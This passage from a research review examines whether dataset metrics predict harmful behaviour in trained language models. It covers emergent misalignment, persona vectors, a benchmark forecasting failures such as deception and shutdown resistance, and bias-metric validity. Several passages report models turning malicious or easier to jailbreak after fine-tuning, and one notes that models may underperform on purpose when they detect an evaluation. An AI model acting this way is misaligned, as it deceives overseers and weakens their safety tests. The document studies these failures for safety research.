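The OpenAI team's explanation of emergent misalignment suggests what to measure. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Answering with insecure code is something a malicious character would do, so fine-tuning on such answers strengthens that character, and its other habits come with it. The team found an internal feature of GPT-4o that was active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. (Researchers still disagree about the cause: *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points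 out that the competing accounts rest on different data and models, so nobody can yet test them against one another.)

This feature also became more active once 5% of the training answers were bad, when the model still gave no malicious answers in the behavioural test. But the researchers had to fine-tune the model to see the change.

Runjin Chen and colleagues, also in 2025, used persona vectors to examine the data before training. Persona vectors are directions in a model's internal activity. Moskvoretskii and colleagues later traced them back to early pretraining by contrasting texts about opposite characters. *Persona Matters* (2026) describes a procedure that instead contrasts the model's own answers to the same questions under two sets of instructions, one encouraging a trait, such as sycophancy, and the other encouraging its opposite. The researcher keeps only answers that another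 model judges to make sense and to show the intended trait.

To assess a training example, the auditor measures the model's activity as it processes the example's answer, and again as it processes the answer it would have given by itself. The projection difference is how far apart the two are along the persona vector v:

Δ = (h_training − h_own) · v / |v|

The subtraction matters because some prompts call for the trait. If a user asks for a villain's speech, any good answer will lie far along the "evil" direction. The difference is large only when the training answer lies much further along that direction than the model's own answer would. Averaging the difference over all the examples gives a score for the dataset.

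*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that these vectors predicted the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the projection difference also flagged examples that ordinary content filters missed.

Generating the model's own answer to every prompt takes a lot of compute. *DataShield* (2026) avoids this by comparing the model's activity on the training answer with its activity at the last word of the prompt. It used this estimate to rank apparently harmless examples by how strongly they pushed a model towards compliance. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-ranked examples made two small models much easier to prompt into giving harmful answers, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-ranked left their safety intact. Although this result covers only one kind of failure, it is better evidence than a correlation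 within one dataset, because *DataShield* chose data by the score, trained models on it and saw the outcome change.

An auditor using this method also has to decide in advance which traits to look for. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two styles of training text that taught a model the same seven false facts, and measured both along eight persona vectors. Only the sycophancy vector distinguished the two styles for every fact. The study concludes that the method can't flag a dataset whose failure nobody anticipated, which is the most important case for screening.

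Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, try to avoid a fixed list of concepts to search for. Their data are pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, of the kind developers use in post-training. They break the model's internal activity down into many features and test which of these differ between the preferred and rejected answers. The developer then sees the resulting concepts and decides which ones the model should not learn. The researchers used this method to find that training on Dolci, a widely used public dataset, makes a model easier to trick into breaking its rules. The method can find a concept that nobody thought to search for, but a person still has to recognise it as a problem.

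### Simulating the training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, don't need to name a trait before they analyse the data. They run the model on each training example without updating it, record its internal activity at the last word, and average over the examples:

h_data = (1/n) Σ h_i

They then ask the model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and add a multiple of this average to its activity as it answers:

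a′ = a + α h_data

The share of answers that name a given animal is the forecast of what the model would say after training. For one model, Qwen3-14B, forecasting took about a fifth of the computing time needed to train and test it. People and language models had screened the datasets to remove any sign of the target.

| Target | Named before training | Named after training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
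| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The first two forecasts are impressive because a keyword search and a language model that read the data both detected nothing. The third correctly predicts a rise but underestimates it by nearly its full size. The fourth predicts a change in the wrong direction. New York City's rate fell even further, to 0.8%, when the model was trained on ordinary data with no bias. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences often drift during such training, and that those with a high initial probability drift most, which may explain the fall.

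The forecasts also depend on α, the strength of the added signal. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried a range of values and reported the best result. An auditor who hasn't trained the model doesn't know which value gives the best forecasts, so the method would probably do worse in practice than the reported result.

Their safety tests show why predicting the direction of a change is not enough. Fine-tuning on each of four datasets made Qwen3-14B more likely to give unsafe answers, and the method predicted a rise for all four. But it predicted the smallest rises for the two datasets of computer code, which caused the largest. A developer who used the forecasts to choose the safest dataset would have picked one of the two that increased unsafe answers most.

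### Alignment Forecasting

The largest test of whether anyone can make such predictions is the benchmark in *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, September 2026), which has more than 5,000 questions. Each question is whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make a particular failure clearly more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and resistance to shutdown.

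Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 answers that share one kind of fault in one field, such as flattering business advice. The researchers kept only faulty answers that a monitoring model did not flag as unsafe. Six datasets contain accurate answers on subjects like astronomy and law. The other 16 come from two public collections of chatbot training data, and bad examples make up from none to half of each dataset.

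To find the right answers to their questions, the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure, before and after training. Each question has one misaligned option. They counted a failure as having emerged if models chose that option significantly more often after training, and if the average increase Δ was also large enough:

Δ > μ + Kσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change after training on the six accurate datasets. K was chosen for each model so that harmless data would rarely cross the threshold. The threshold allows for the drift that any fine-tuning can cause.

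Their forecaster combines four signals, all available before anyone trains the model.

| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| α, base rate | How often this failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs | +0.96 |
| γ, coherence | How consistently the dataset pushes towards this failure | −0.50 |
| B, broad spillover | The dataset's highest coherence score for any failure | +2.40 |
| b, prior tendency | How often the model picks the misaligned option before training | −0.19 |

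The coherence scores come from two language models. One searches the dataset, reads 100 to 200 of its examples and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. The other uses the report and some raw examples to give a score for each failure. A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning signals into a probability, does the rest:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

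Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average. When all four are average, z is −1.97 and the forecast is 12%. If the dataset scores one standard deviation above average on both γ and B, the forecast rises to 48%. The two content scores are nearly the same (their correlation is 0.97), so the formula can trade one off against the other, and the negative weight on γ doesn't mean that coherent bad data are safer. Removing γ leaves the forecasts just as good.

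The researchers fitted the formula to the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using nine datasets they had not used for the fitting. This mimics the situation of a developer with a new model and new data. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test questions.

### How good the forecasts are

The main score is AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the skin-lesion experiments. When each of the 95 cases where the failure emerged is paired with each of the 331 where it didn't, the forecaster ranks the case with the failure as riskier in about 80% of the pairs.

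| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model, asked about itself | 0.448 |
| Leading language models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| Base rate of the failure alone | 0.713 |
| Leading models shown how weaker models turned out on the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Base rate and prior tendency, without reading the data | 0.736 |
| All four signals | 0.801 |

Even the best language models were therefore worse at this than a table of how common each failure is. An auditor who pastes a dataset into a chatbot and asks whether the data are safe should not put much weight on the reply.

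AUROC measures only how well a forecaster ranks cases. A forecaster that gave every emerging failure 2% and every other case 1% would score a perfect 1 and be useless for deciding what to do. Calibration measures whether events happen as often as forecast, so about 30% of the cases given a 30% chance should happen. Chen, Lee and colleagues' forecasts were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for language models asked directly. The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, counted as 1 or 0. Their score was 0.134, a modest improvement on the 0.173 they would have got by forecasting the true average, 22%, for every case.

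Choosing between datasets required reading the data. For a single failure, such as deception, the base rate is the same for every dataset, so it ranks cases no better than chance. Adding the model's prior tendency raised the AUROC to 0.70, and also adding the content scores raised it to 0.79.

The benchmark also gives a rough idea of how much of the variation in outcomes a metric of the data alone could explain. Chen, Lee and colleagues attributed 33% of that variation to the dataset, 19% to the model and 8% to the type of failure. The remaining 40% came from particular models reacting differently to particular datasets, together with random error. Three of the forecaster's four signals don't depend on the model, so the researchers describe it as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is.

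### Filtering data with the forecasts

A forecast is more useful if it helps a developer fix the data. The researchers took 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset that had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter, and removed 244 of them based on the forecaster's output. They then trained models on the rest and, as a check, on a version with 244 conversations removed at random. The table shows the average increase in misaligned choices, in percentage points.

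| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering helped all three models a little. For GPT-4.1, however, removing conversations at random helped more, so that model's improvement can't be attributed to the forecasts. UltraChat contains few harmful examples. When the researchers replaced a tenth of it with flattering business advice, filtering cut the increase by 26% in one model and 59% in another.

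Filtering had no clear benefit in open-ended conversations. Chen, Lee and colleagues tested this with Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic. One model talks to the target for up to 30 turns, and another rates how concerning the target's behaviour is, from 1 to 10. Across 1,500 conversations per version, GPT-4.1 averaged 2.82 before training, 2.95 after training on the unfiltered data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The difference between the last two could easily be chance. In conversations limited to ten turns, the model trained on the filtered data did no better than the one trained on the unfiltered data.

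### Which surrogate criteria the forecasts meet

Of the methods for examining data before training, this one comes closest to showing a trial-level association. The researchers trained many models on many datasets and checked whether a score for each dataset predicted the change in behaviour. Across datasets, the correlation between the spillover score B and the number of failures that emerged was 0.79 (R² = 0.62). That R² is slightly higher than the 0.57 that Molenberghs and colleagues judged too low in colorectal cancer. The correlation also overstates how well the score predicts, because the collection includes datasets written to be faulty and others written to be harmless, which are easier to tell apart than two ordinary datasets.

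The 426 test questions are also not all independent trials, because they come from only 27 combinations of model and dataset, and six of the nine test datasets are versions of UltraChat. When the researchers randomly divided their models and datasets 200 times, AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. The forecaster beat chance in every division, but its accuracy on a new collection of data is uncertain.

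The dataset's score doesn't meet Prentice's condition. If it captured everything that mattered, knowing which model a developer planned to train would add nothing to the forecast, but in the benchmark that knowledge clearly helps. No one has calculated a threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the score that would justify expecting less misbehaviour. The GPT-4.1 result suggests that for some models such a threshold could be hard to reach by filtering.

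The forecasts also predict a model's multiple-choice answers, which are only a stand-in for how it treats people. The evidence covers only fine-tuning on about 1,000 example answers, not pretraining, where datasets are far larger, or training by reward, where the model generates its own text.

Within those limits, a developer can use the forecasts to decide which of several fine-tuning datasets to inspect or test first. Using them as a target is riskier. Chen, Lee and colleagues suggest that the forecaster could one day be used to reward a model for writing training data with a low predicted risk. But their benchmark contains no data written to lower the forecast, so it can't show whether such data would be safer or would only get a lower forecast.

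## Do measurements of the model match harm to people?

Chen, Lee and colleagues forecast how a model will answer multiple-choice questions. Most other evidence on dataset metrics is also limited to tests of models, which are themselves only a surrogate for harm to people.

Hardly any of this research follows the people affected. Researchers mostly compare one measurement of a model with another that is closer to real use. In these comparisons, the two measurements can agree well when they cover the same words, people and task, but they often disagree otherwise.

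### Intrinsic measures and task measures

Researchers first studied this question with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software used to represent the meanings of words. The most common intrinsic measure for embeddings, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), starts from how much closer a word t is to male words than to female words:

s(t) = mean similarity of t to male words − mean similarity of t to female words

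WEAT sums s(t) over one list of words, such as stereotypically male jobs, and subtracts the sum over another list, such as stereotypically female jobs. A score of zero means neither list is closer to the male words.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether a lower WEAT score leads to fairer software. They made embeddings more or less biased by removing sentences from the training text or by adjusting the finished embedding. They used each embedding to train software that detects hate speech or works out whom a pronoun refers to (coreference resolution), and measured the gap in performance between groups.

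Across hundreds of models, the researchers found no correlation that held for every task and language. For English hate speech, a higher WEAT score went with a larger gap in the share of hate speech detected when they adjusted finished embeddings, but with a smaller gap when they edited the training text. A developer who had validated WEAT on adjusted embeddings would therefore have misjudged the effect of editing the data.

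Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the standard WEAT word lists didn't match the tasks. The lists cover subjects such as maths and the arts, while the coreference test is about jobs such as physician and secretary. They took new word lists from each task's data and repeated the comparison with 45 embeddings. The table gives the range of correlations across two kinds of embedding and three measures of performance.

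| Task and type of bias | Standard WEAT lists | Lists from the task's data |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

Matching the words produced a strong correlation for coreference and almost none for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest the difference arises because coreference software mainly has to link a job to a pronoun, which is close to what WEAT measures, whereas a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. They also used the matched lists to alter the embeddings, so their changes acted directly on the words in the coreference test, and the strong correlation may not hold for other kinds of change.

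Even for coreference, when the WEAT score was a perfect zero, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, still differed by about 0.1 between stereotyped and unstereotyped sentences. A correlation between the two measures therefore doesn't guarantee that software with a WEAT score of zero performs equally well on both kinds of sentence.

In language models, whether an intrinsic measure of bias tracks unfair predictions can depend on the text used to compute it. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) studied models that predict people's occupations from their biographies. Its intrinsic measure was how easily a researcher could extract gender from a model's internal activity. Across models trained on different versions of the data, this measure correlated with unfairness in the predictions (r² = 0.567) when both were computed from biographies. Computing the intrinsic measure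 from coreference sentences instead lowered r² to 0.025 for the same models.

The choice of test data can reverse the apparent effect of a dataset metric. Orgad and Belinkov compared the share of women in an occupation's training biographies with the gap in precision, the share of the model's predictions of that occupation that are correct. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test set. On test sets with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, it was −0.80 or −0.89, depending on the balancing method.

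For example, a hypothetical model might recognise 80% of female nurses and 70% of male nurses, and wrongly label 10 of 500 other women and 5 of 500 other men as nurses.

| Nurses in the test set | Precision for women | Precision for men |
|---|---|---|
| 90 women, 10 men | 72/82 = 88% | 7/12 = 58% |
| 50 women, 50 men | 40/50 = 80% | 35/40 = 88% |

The model makes the same kinds of error on both sets, but it looks better for women on one and better for men on the other. An auditor validating a dataset metric therefore has to choose the test population before looking at the correlation, and justify that choice by who will use the system.

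Small changes in wording also affect bias scores. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) inserted words into template sentences that are supposed to add no meaning. Scores from "There is the ..." had a slightly negative correlation with scores from "The ... is there". Across five language models, some intrinsic measures tracked bias in predicting occupations, but CrowS-Pairs tracked it less closely. CrowS-Pairs is one of the two tests that Yahia and colleagues used to compare 25 pretraining datasets, so a dataset that did well in their study would not necessarily produce a fairer hiring tool.

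Later research gives some reason for optimism. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes much of the conflict between earlier findings to mismatched metrics, and uses the same metrics for both kinds of bias. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) reduced an intrinsic bias directly by training three language models to give "women" and "men" more equal probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. When they used the models to classify people in credit, income and employment data, the decisions became fairer in most settings, with no significant loss of accuracy. The questions and the decisions involved the same kinds of economic stereotype, which fits the lesson about matching. But the researchers changed the models and not the pretraining data, so the result doesn't show that a cleaner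 corpus would have the same effect.

### Benchmarks and realistic use

A task measure can still test something people rarely do with a model. For example, a popular type of benchmark has the model guess whether a girl or a boy is better at maths, which few users would ask a chatbot to do. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) called such benchmarks "trick tests" in *Bias in Language Models* and compared them with three more realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, describing imaginary users of a product, and creating exercises for English learners. They scored seven models on each task, using three formulas for gender bias in occupations.

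The middle of the three Llama 2 sizes was the least biased on every trick test, but in only two of the nine combinations of realistic task and formula. Choosing a size at random would identify the least biased one in three of the nine, on average. The realistic tasks also gave conflicting results, so a developer could not safely replace the trick tests with a single realistic task, such as writing bedtime stories, and apply the result to every product.

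Two years later, the problem remains for much stronger models. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten tests of occupational gender bias on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. Eight tests detected bias. On the other two, including the widely used benchmark BBQ, the models nearly always gave neutral answers.

The eight tests ranked the models inconsistently by how biased they were. Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement between rankings and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.07, while random rankings would average 0.12. The direction of the bias also differed between tests. When models had to choose between equally good job candidates, they mostly favoured women, but their free writing mostly followed stereotypes. A developer who relied on the hiring test might edit the training data in the opposite direction from one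 who relied on the writing test.

Guey and colleagues think that the tests measure different things, because agreement between the tests did not improve when they added six weaker models that differed more from one another. Random error could also explain part of the disagreement. The tests had only 12 to 40 questions each, and at least four of the six tests in that comparison still ranked the models unreliably.

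The format of a test affects how much bias it finds. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports average bias scores of 27.23 when models wrote stories, 4.67 when they explained terms and 1.48 when they answered exam-style questions. If a developer changed a dataset and saw no difference on exam-style questions, that could be because those questions detect little bias in any model.

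A test can also exaggerate the risk. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight models to divide 100 points among possible social backgrounds for people with various Chilean surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the high-status options 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones. The models then scored candidates for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid who differed only in surname. Gemini's scores for the two groups of surnames differed by 0.01 points on average, and for five of the eight models the difference was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation.

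Across the eight models, the correlation between association and unequal treatment was 0.20. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the correlation alone is very weak evidence. The near-equal scores are better evidence that a model can contain a stereotyped association without treating candidates unequally. However, the candidates were invented, and their files contained clear evidence of merit. A model might rely more on a surname when the file gives little other information.

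### Training on the test and suspecting a test

A model may score well on a test because it was trained on similar questions. Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older versions of Anthropic's model Claude on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas. The models did better on that test but not in separate audits of their behaviour. An auditor can search the post-training data for cases that resemble the test. If there are many, the score is weak evidence of how the model behaves in other situations.

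Models may also behave differently in tests than with real users. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation, so a test that finds no harm is weaker evidence.

Dataset metrics, such as a count of toxic documents, have the advantage that they don't change when a model detects that it is being tested. But researchers have to validate these metrics against measurements of model behaviour. If models behave better during tests, a dataset change that makes deployed models more dangerous could appear harmless in the validation study.

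### Why a clean test can't rule out a rare harm

Even a realistic test that the model doesn't recognise may be too small. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p, and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in n prompts is:

P(none) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Kaur applies this formula to red-team evaluations, tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful answers. One widely used set, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

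| True rate of harmful answers | Missed by 520 prompts | Missed by 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed to miss it less than 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | about 30,000 |

Finding no harmful answers to 520 prompts is therefore good evidence against a harm that occurs once in 100 answers, but almost no evidence against one that occurs once in 10,000. It shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 0.57%. At that rate, a million similar conversations would include about 5,700 harmful ones.

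Comparing two datasets takes even more prompts. Suppose filtering the data halves the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. Kaur calculates that a developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each of the two models to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A harm ten times rarer would require about ten times as many prompts.

These figures hold only if the prompts are independent, but many prompts are variations on a few templates. If prompts come in groups of ten and the correlation between answers within a group is 0.1, then 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

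Testing a model on more prompts doesn't help if the prompts are unlike the ones people will use. Kaur compared two test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The test prompts may be closer to what malicious users write, but Kaur found no large public collection of such prompts. Without evidence that the test resembles real use, we can't use a clean result to put an upper limit on the rate of harm after release.

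Skilled testers can do better than a fixed list. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a team's attack would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attack would be as informative as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts for judging whether the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 or half that. To know those percentages, the team must try the attack on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

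Another approach is to extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did. The highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so a test with 1,000 queries can forecast how likely the worst queries among 100,000 are to produce the behaviour. This could reveal a risk before any harmful answer appears, but the forecast depends on the test queries resembling those that users will send.

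### Correlations along a chain

Even if a dataset metric predicts a test score and the test score predicts harm, the metric can be unrelated to harm, or even negatively related to it. An auditor therefore can't rely on those two findings alone instead of measuring harm.

In a made-up example, a developer trains five chatbots, each on a different dataset, and runs a test that counts each chatbot's insults and bad advice. Toxic pages in the datasets cause the insults, but only the bad advice harms people.

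| Dataset | Toxic pages | Test failures (insults + bad advice) | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 |
| B | 2% | 2 + 5 = 7 | 5 |
| C | 3% | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 |
| D | 4% | 4 + 2 = 6 | 2 |
| E | 5% | 5 + 4 = 9 | 4 |

The toxicity rate correlates with test failures at 0.67, and test failures correlate with harm, also at 0.67. Both correlations are higher than the 0.43 and 0.59 that Steed and colleagues found between intrinsic and task measures. Yet the correlation between the toxicity rate and harm is −0.10. If the developer chose the dataset with the fewest toxic pages, the model would score better on the test than it would with most of the other datasets, but it would harm three people instead of the one harmed with dataset C.

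The formula that limited the correlation between Falcon 2's answers and The Pile gives the general rule. If the correlations at the two steps are r₁ and r₂, both positive, the correlation from end to end is certain to be positive only when:

r₁² + r₂² > 1

If two steps in a chain each have a correlation of 0.8, the correlation between the two ends is at least 0.28. But the path from a dataset metric to harm has three steps: from the metric to a measure of the model, from that measure to the model's behaviour on a task, and from that behaviour to harm. If all three correlations are 0.8, the correlation between the metric and harm could be as low as −0.35.

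Chen, Lee and colleagues' dataset score had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failures that emerged on their multiple-choice questions. This guarantees that the score correlates positively with harm only if the number of failures has a correlation above 0.61 with harm across the same datasets. Their study did not measure that second correlation.

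## How a dataset metric could be validated

To validate a dataset metric, researchers would have to measure its trial-level association with harm to people across many dataset changes. The nearest precedent is how companies decide when to launch software changes.

### When an evaluation can replace a live experiment

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) uses the example of a company that changes its customer-support chatbot. The company can run an offline evaluation, in which the old and new versions answer the same test questions and a language model judges the answers. Or it can run a live experiment (an A/B test), in which it randomly gives each customer one version and counts how many problems get solved. The company would like to skip the live experiment. In the medical terms, the evaluation score is the surrogate, the live result is the true endpoint, and each product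 change is a trial.

Companies usually check that the judge agrees with people about individual answers. Schultzberg proves that even a much stricter requirement, Prentice's condition, doesn't ensure that a company can tell from the score whether a change helps users. In one constructed set of experiments, every change raises the score by one or two points and affects users only through the score, so Prentice's condition holds in every experiment. But a higher score helps users in half of the experiments and hurts them in the other half, so a company that saw only the scores could predict the effect on users no better than chance.

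A score can also fail Prentice's condition and still predict the average live gain perfectly. In a second construction, the average gain in the score always equals the average live gain. But each user's score is a noisy reading, so knowing which version a user received still improves the prediction for that user, and Prentice's condition fails. Chen, Lee and colleagues' dataset score also fails the condition, but it could still predict which changes to a dataset reduce harm.

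Noise makes a surrogate look worse than it is. If the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, then:

apparent R² = κ_S × κ_T × true R²

κ_S is the share of the variation in the measured surrogate effects that is real and not noise, and κ_T is the same share for the true endpoint. With shares of 0.8 and 0.5, a true R² of 0.6 appears as 0.24. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the noise variance, which companies can estimate from each experiment, before computing R².

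Under a rule based on the corrected figures, the company launches a change if the evaluation puts the risk of no live benefit at 10% or less, drops it if the chance of a benefit is 10% or less, and otherwise runs a live experiment. The table shows how this rule would work for a hypothetical chatbot.

| True R² | Score gain needed to launch | Launch | Drop | Test live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 3% | under 1% | 97% |
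| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27% | 16% | 57% |

Even an excellent surrogate would therefore leave more than half of the changes to live testing.

Schultzberg tried the method on 183 experiments from the website Upworthy, each comparing two headlines for the same article. A language model rated from 0 to 100 how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the live outcome was the share of readers who clicked. After the correction for noise, R² was 0.023. A headline would have had to gain 134 points on the 100-point scale to qualify for launch, so all 183 experiments required live testing under the rule. A clear headline doesn't necessarily attract more clicks, so this result is weak evidence about evaluations designed to predict clicks, but it does show that the rule requires live testing when a surrogate is weak.

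### Designing the study

Suppose a company wants to know whether removing toxic pages from its pretraining data will make its support chatbot insult fewer customers. The metric is the share of pages that a classifier flags as toxic, and the harm is the share of customers who report that the chatbot insulted them.

Researchers first have to decide which changes to the data the study covers, such as removing whole pages from general web text. Mixing different kinds of change can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any one kind. If removing forum pages greatly reduces both toxicity in the data and insults from the trained model, and removing news pages reduces both slightly, the metric will seem to predict harm even if larger drops in toxicity aren't associated with fewer insults within either group. Schultzberg constructs two groups that each have an R² of zero but have an R² of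 0.81 when combined.

The study should also include dataset changes that worsen the metric's value. If researchers include only datasets that have already passed some check, the correction for noise can greatly overstate R². In one of Schultzberg's examples, it turns a true R² of 0.6 into an apparent R² of 1.

For each change, the researchers train one model on the original data and one on the changed data. Li and colleagues found that post-training can reverse the effect of toxic text, so both models need the same post-training as the real product.

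Normally the two training runs would differ only in the data. But *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that slightly increasing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, reversed which of two versions of a corpus produced the better small model. If the company normally adjusts the learning rate to suit its data, the study should do so for both models. Otherwise it could measure how well each dataset suits one learning rate.

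The company then randomly assigns customers to the two models and compares how many report insults. Kaur calculates that it would need about 3,700 conversations with each model to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%. As in a drug trial, someone should monitor the results and stop the experiment if one model proves much worse. No company could ethically run such an experiment for harms as serious as encouraging suicide. Researchers would have to use the model's results on a test instead, which would validate the metric only as a predictor of those results.

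The researchers repeat each comparison with several seeds and average the results. They then fit a line across all the dataset changes:

ΔH_i = θ0 + θ1 ΔM_i + e_i

ΔM_i is the cut in the toxicity rate for change i, ΔH_i is the fall in the share of customers insulted, and e_i is the part of ΔH_i that the metric doesn't predict.

Unlike most medical surrogates, a dataset metric has no sampling error if the classifier reads every page, so κ_S is 1. But the classifier can be biased. If the company uses the same classifier to remove toxic pages and to measure the result, the toxic pages that remain are the ones it misses, and the measured reduction will be larger than the real one. Schultzberg describes a similar problem with language models as judges. A judge that is three percentage points worse at recognising good answers from the new version can turn a real gain of 2 points into an apparent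 loss of 0.25 points, and adding more test questions doesn't correct the error. The researchers should therefore have people label a sample of pages from both datasets.

Next, researchers need to check the line on corpora and model families they didn't use to fit it. *DATE-LM* (2025) shows why this is needed by comparing how often attacks succeeded on models trained with and without a small amount of unsafe data.

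| Model | Rise on ToxicChat | Rise on JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 4.6 points | 5.4 points |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 6.0 points | 5.4 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.7 points | 4.0 points |

The largest model degraded most on one test and least on the other, so a line fitted to one model may not fit another. If the held-out results lie too far from the line, the researchers should limit their claim to the models they studied.

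Finally, they calculate the smallest cut in toxicity that predicts less harm. They should choose the acceptable risk of being wrong before seeing any results, so that they can't adjust it to favor a filter the company already likes.

### How noise changes the answer

Nobody has measured how much the rate of insulted customers varies with the seed. Suppose it varies as much as the stereotype scores in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, which had a standard deviation of 1.21 points. Suppose also that the true effects of different dataset changes have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and that the true R² is 0.6.

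With one seed per dataset, the calculation is:

1. Each model's score has a noise variance of 1.21², or 1.46.
2. An effect is the difference between two models, so its noise variance is twice that, or 2.93.
3. The variance of the true effects is 1.5², or 2.25.
4. The real share of the measured variation is 2.25 / (2.25 + 2.93), or 0.43.
5. The apparent R² is 0.6 × 0.43, or 0.26.

With five seeds per dataset, the noise variance falls to 2.93 / 5, or 0.59, which raises the real share of the variance to 0.79 and the apparent R² to 0.48.

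The noise also affects how large a cut the company would need. Suppose the changes raise the toxicity rate as often as they lower it, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and on average leave the harm unchanged. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the smallest cut that leaves at most a 10% risk of no benefit is:

smallest cut = 1.28 × 2 × √((1 − R²) / R²)

| Seeds per dataset | Apparent R² | Smallest cut, without correcting for noise |
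|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 4.3 points |
| 5 | 0.48 | 2.7 points |
| 20 | 0.56 | 2.3 points |
| No noise | 0.60 | 2.1 points |

If 4% of the pages in a corpus are toxic, no filter can cut that rate by 4.3 points. A company that used one seed and ignored the noise would wrongly conclude that the metric was useless for that corpus, because a cut of 2.1 points would have been enough.

With the correction, testing more dataset changes can be slightly more useful than running more seeds. With 500 training runs, researchers could test 250 changes with one seed per dataset or 50 changes with five. If they already know how much noise the seeds cause, the 95% interval for the true R² would run from about 0.39 to 0.82 in the first case and from 0.33 to 0.83 in the second. Measuring that noise requires repeating some runs with different seeds, but researchers may be able to estimate it with less compute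 from the variation between the last few saved copies of a single run. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that benchmarks whose scores varied more between these copies also varied more between seeds.

A few dozen changes would be too few for a reliable rule. In Schultzberg's simulations with a 5% limit on the risk, a rule based on 100 past changes exceeded the limit 20% of the time, and a rule based on 400 exceeded it 6% of the time.

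### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

Almost no one could afford to train hundreds of pairs of large models. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) used about 820,000 hours on H100 chips to train 1,050 models on 25 corpora, and the largest models had only a billion parameters.

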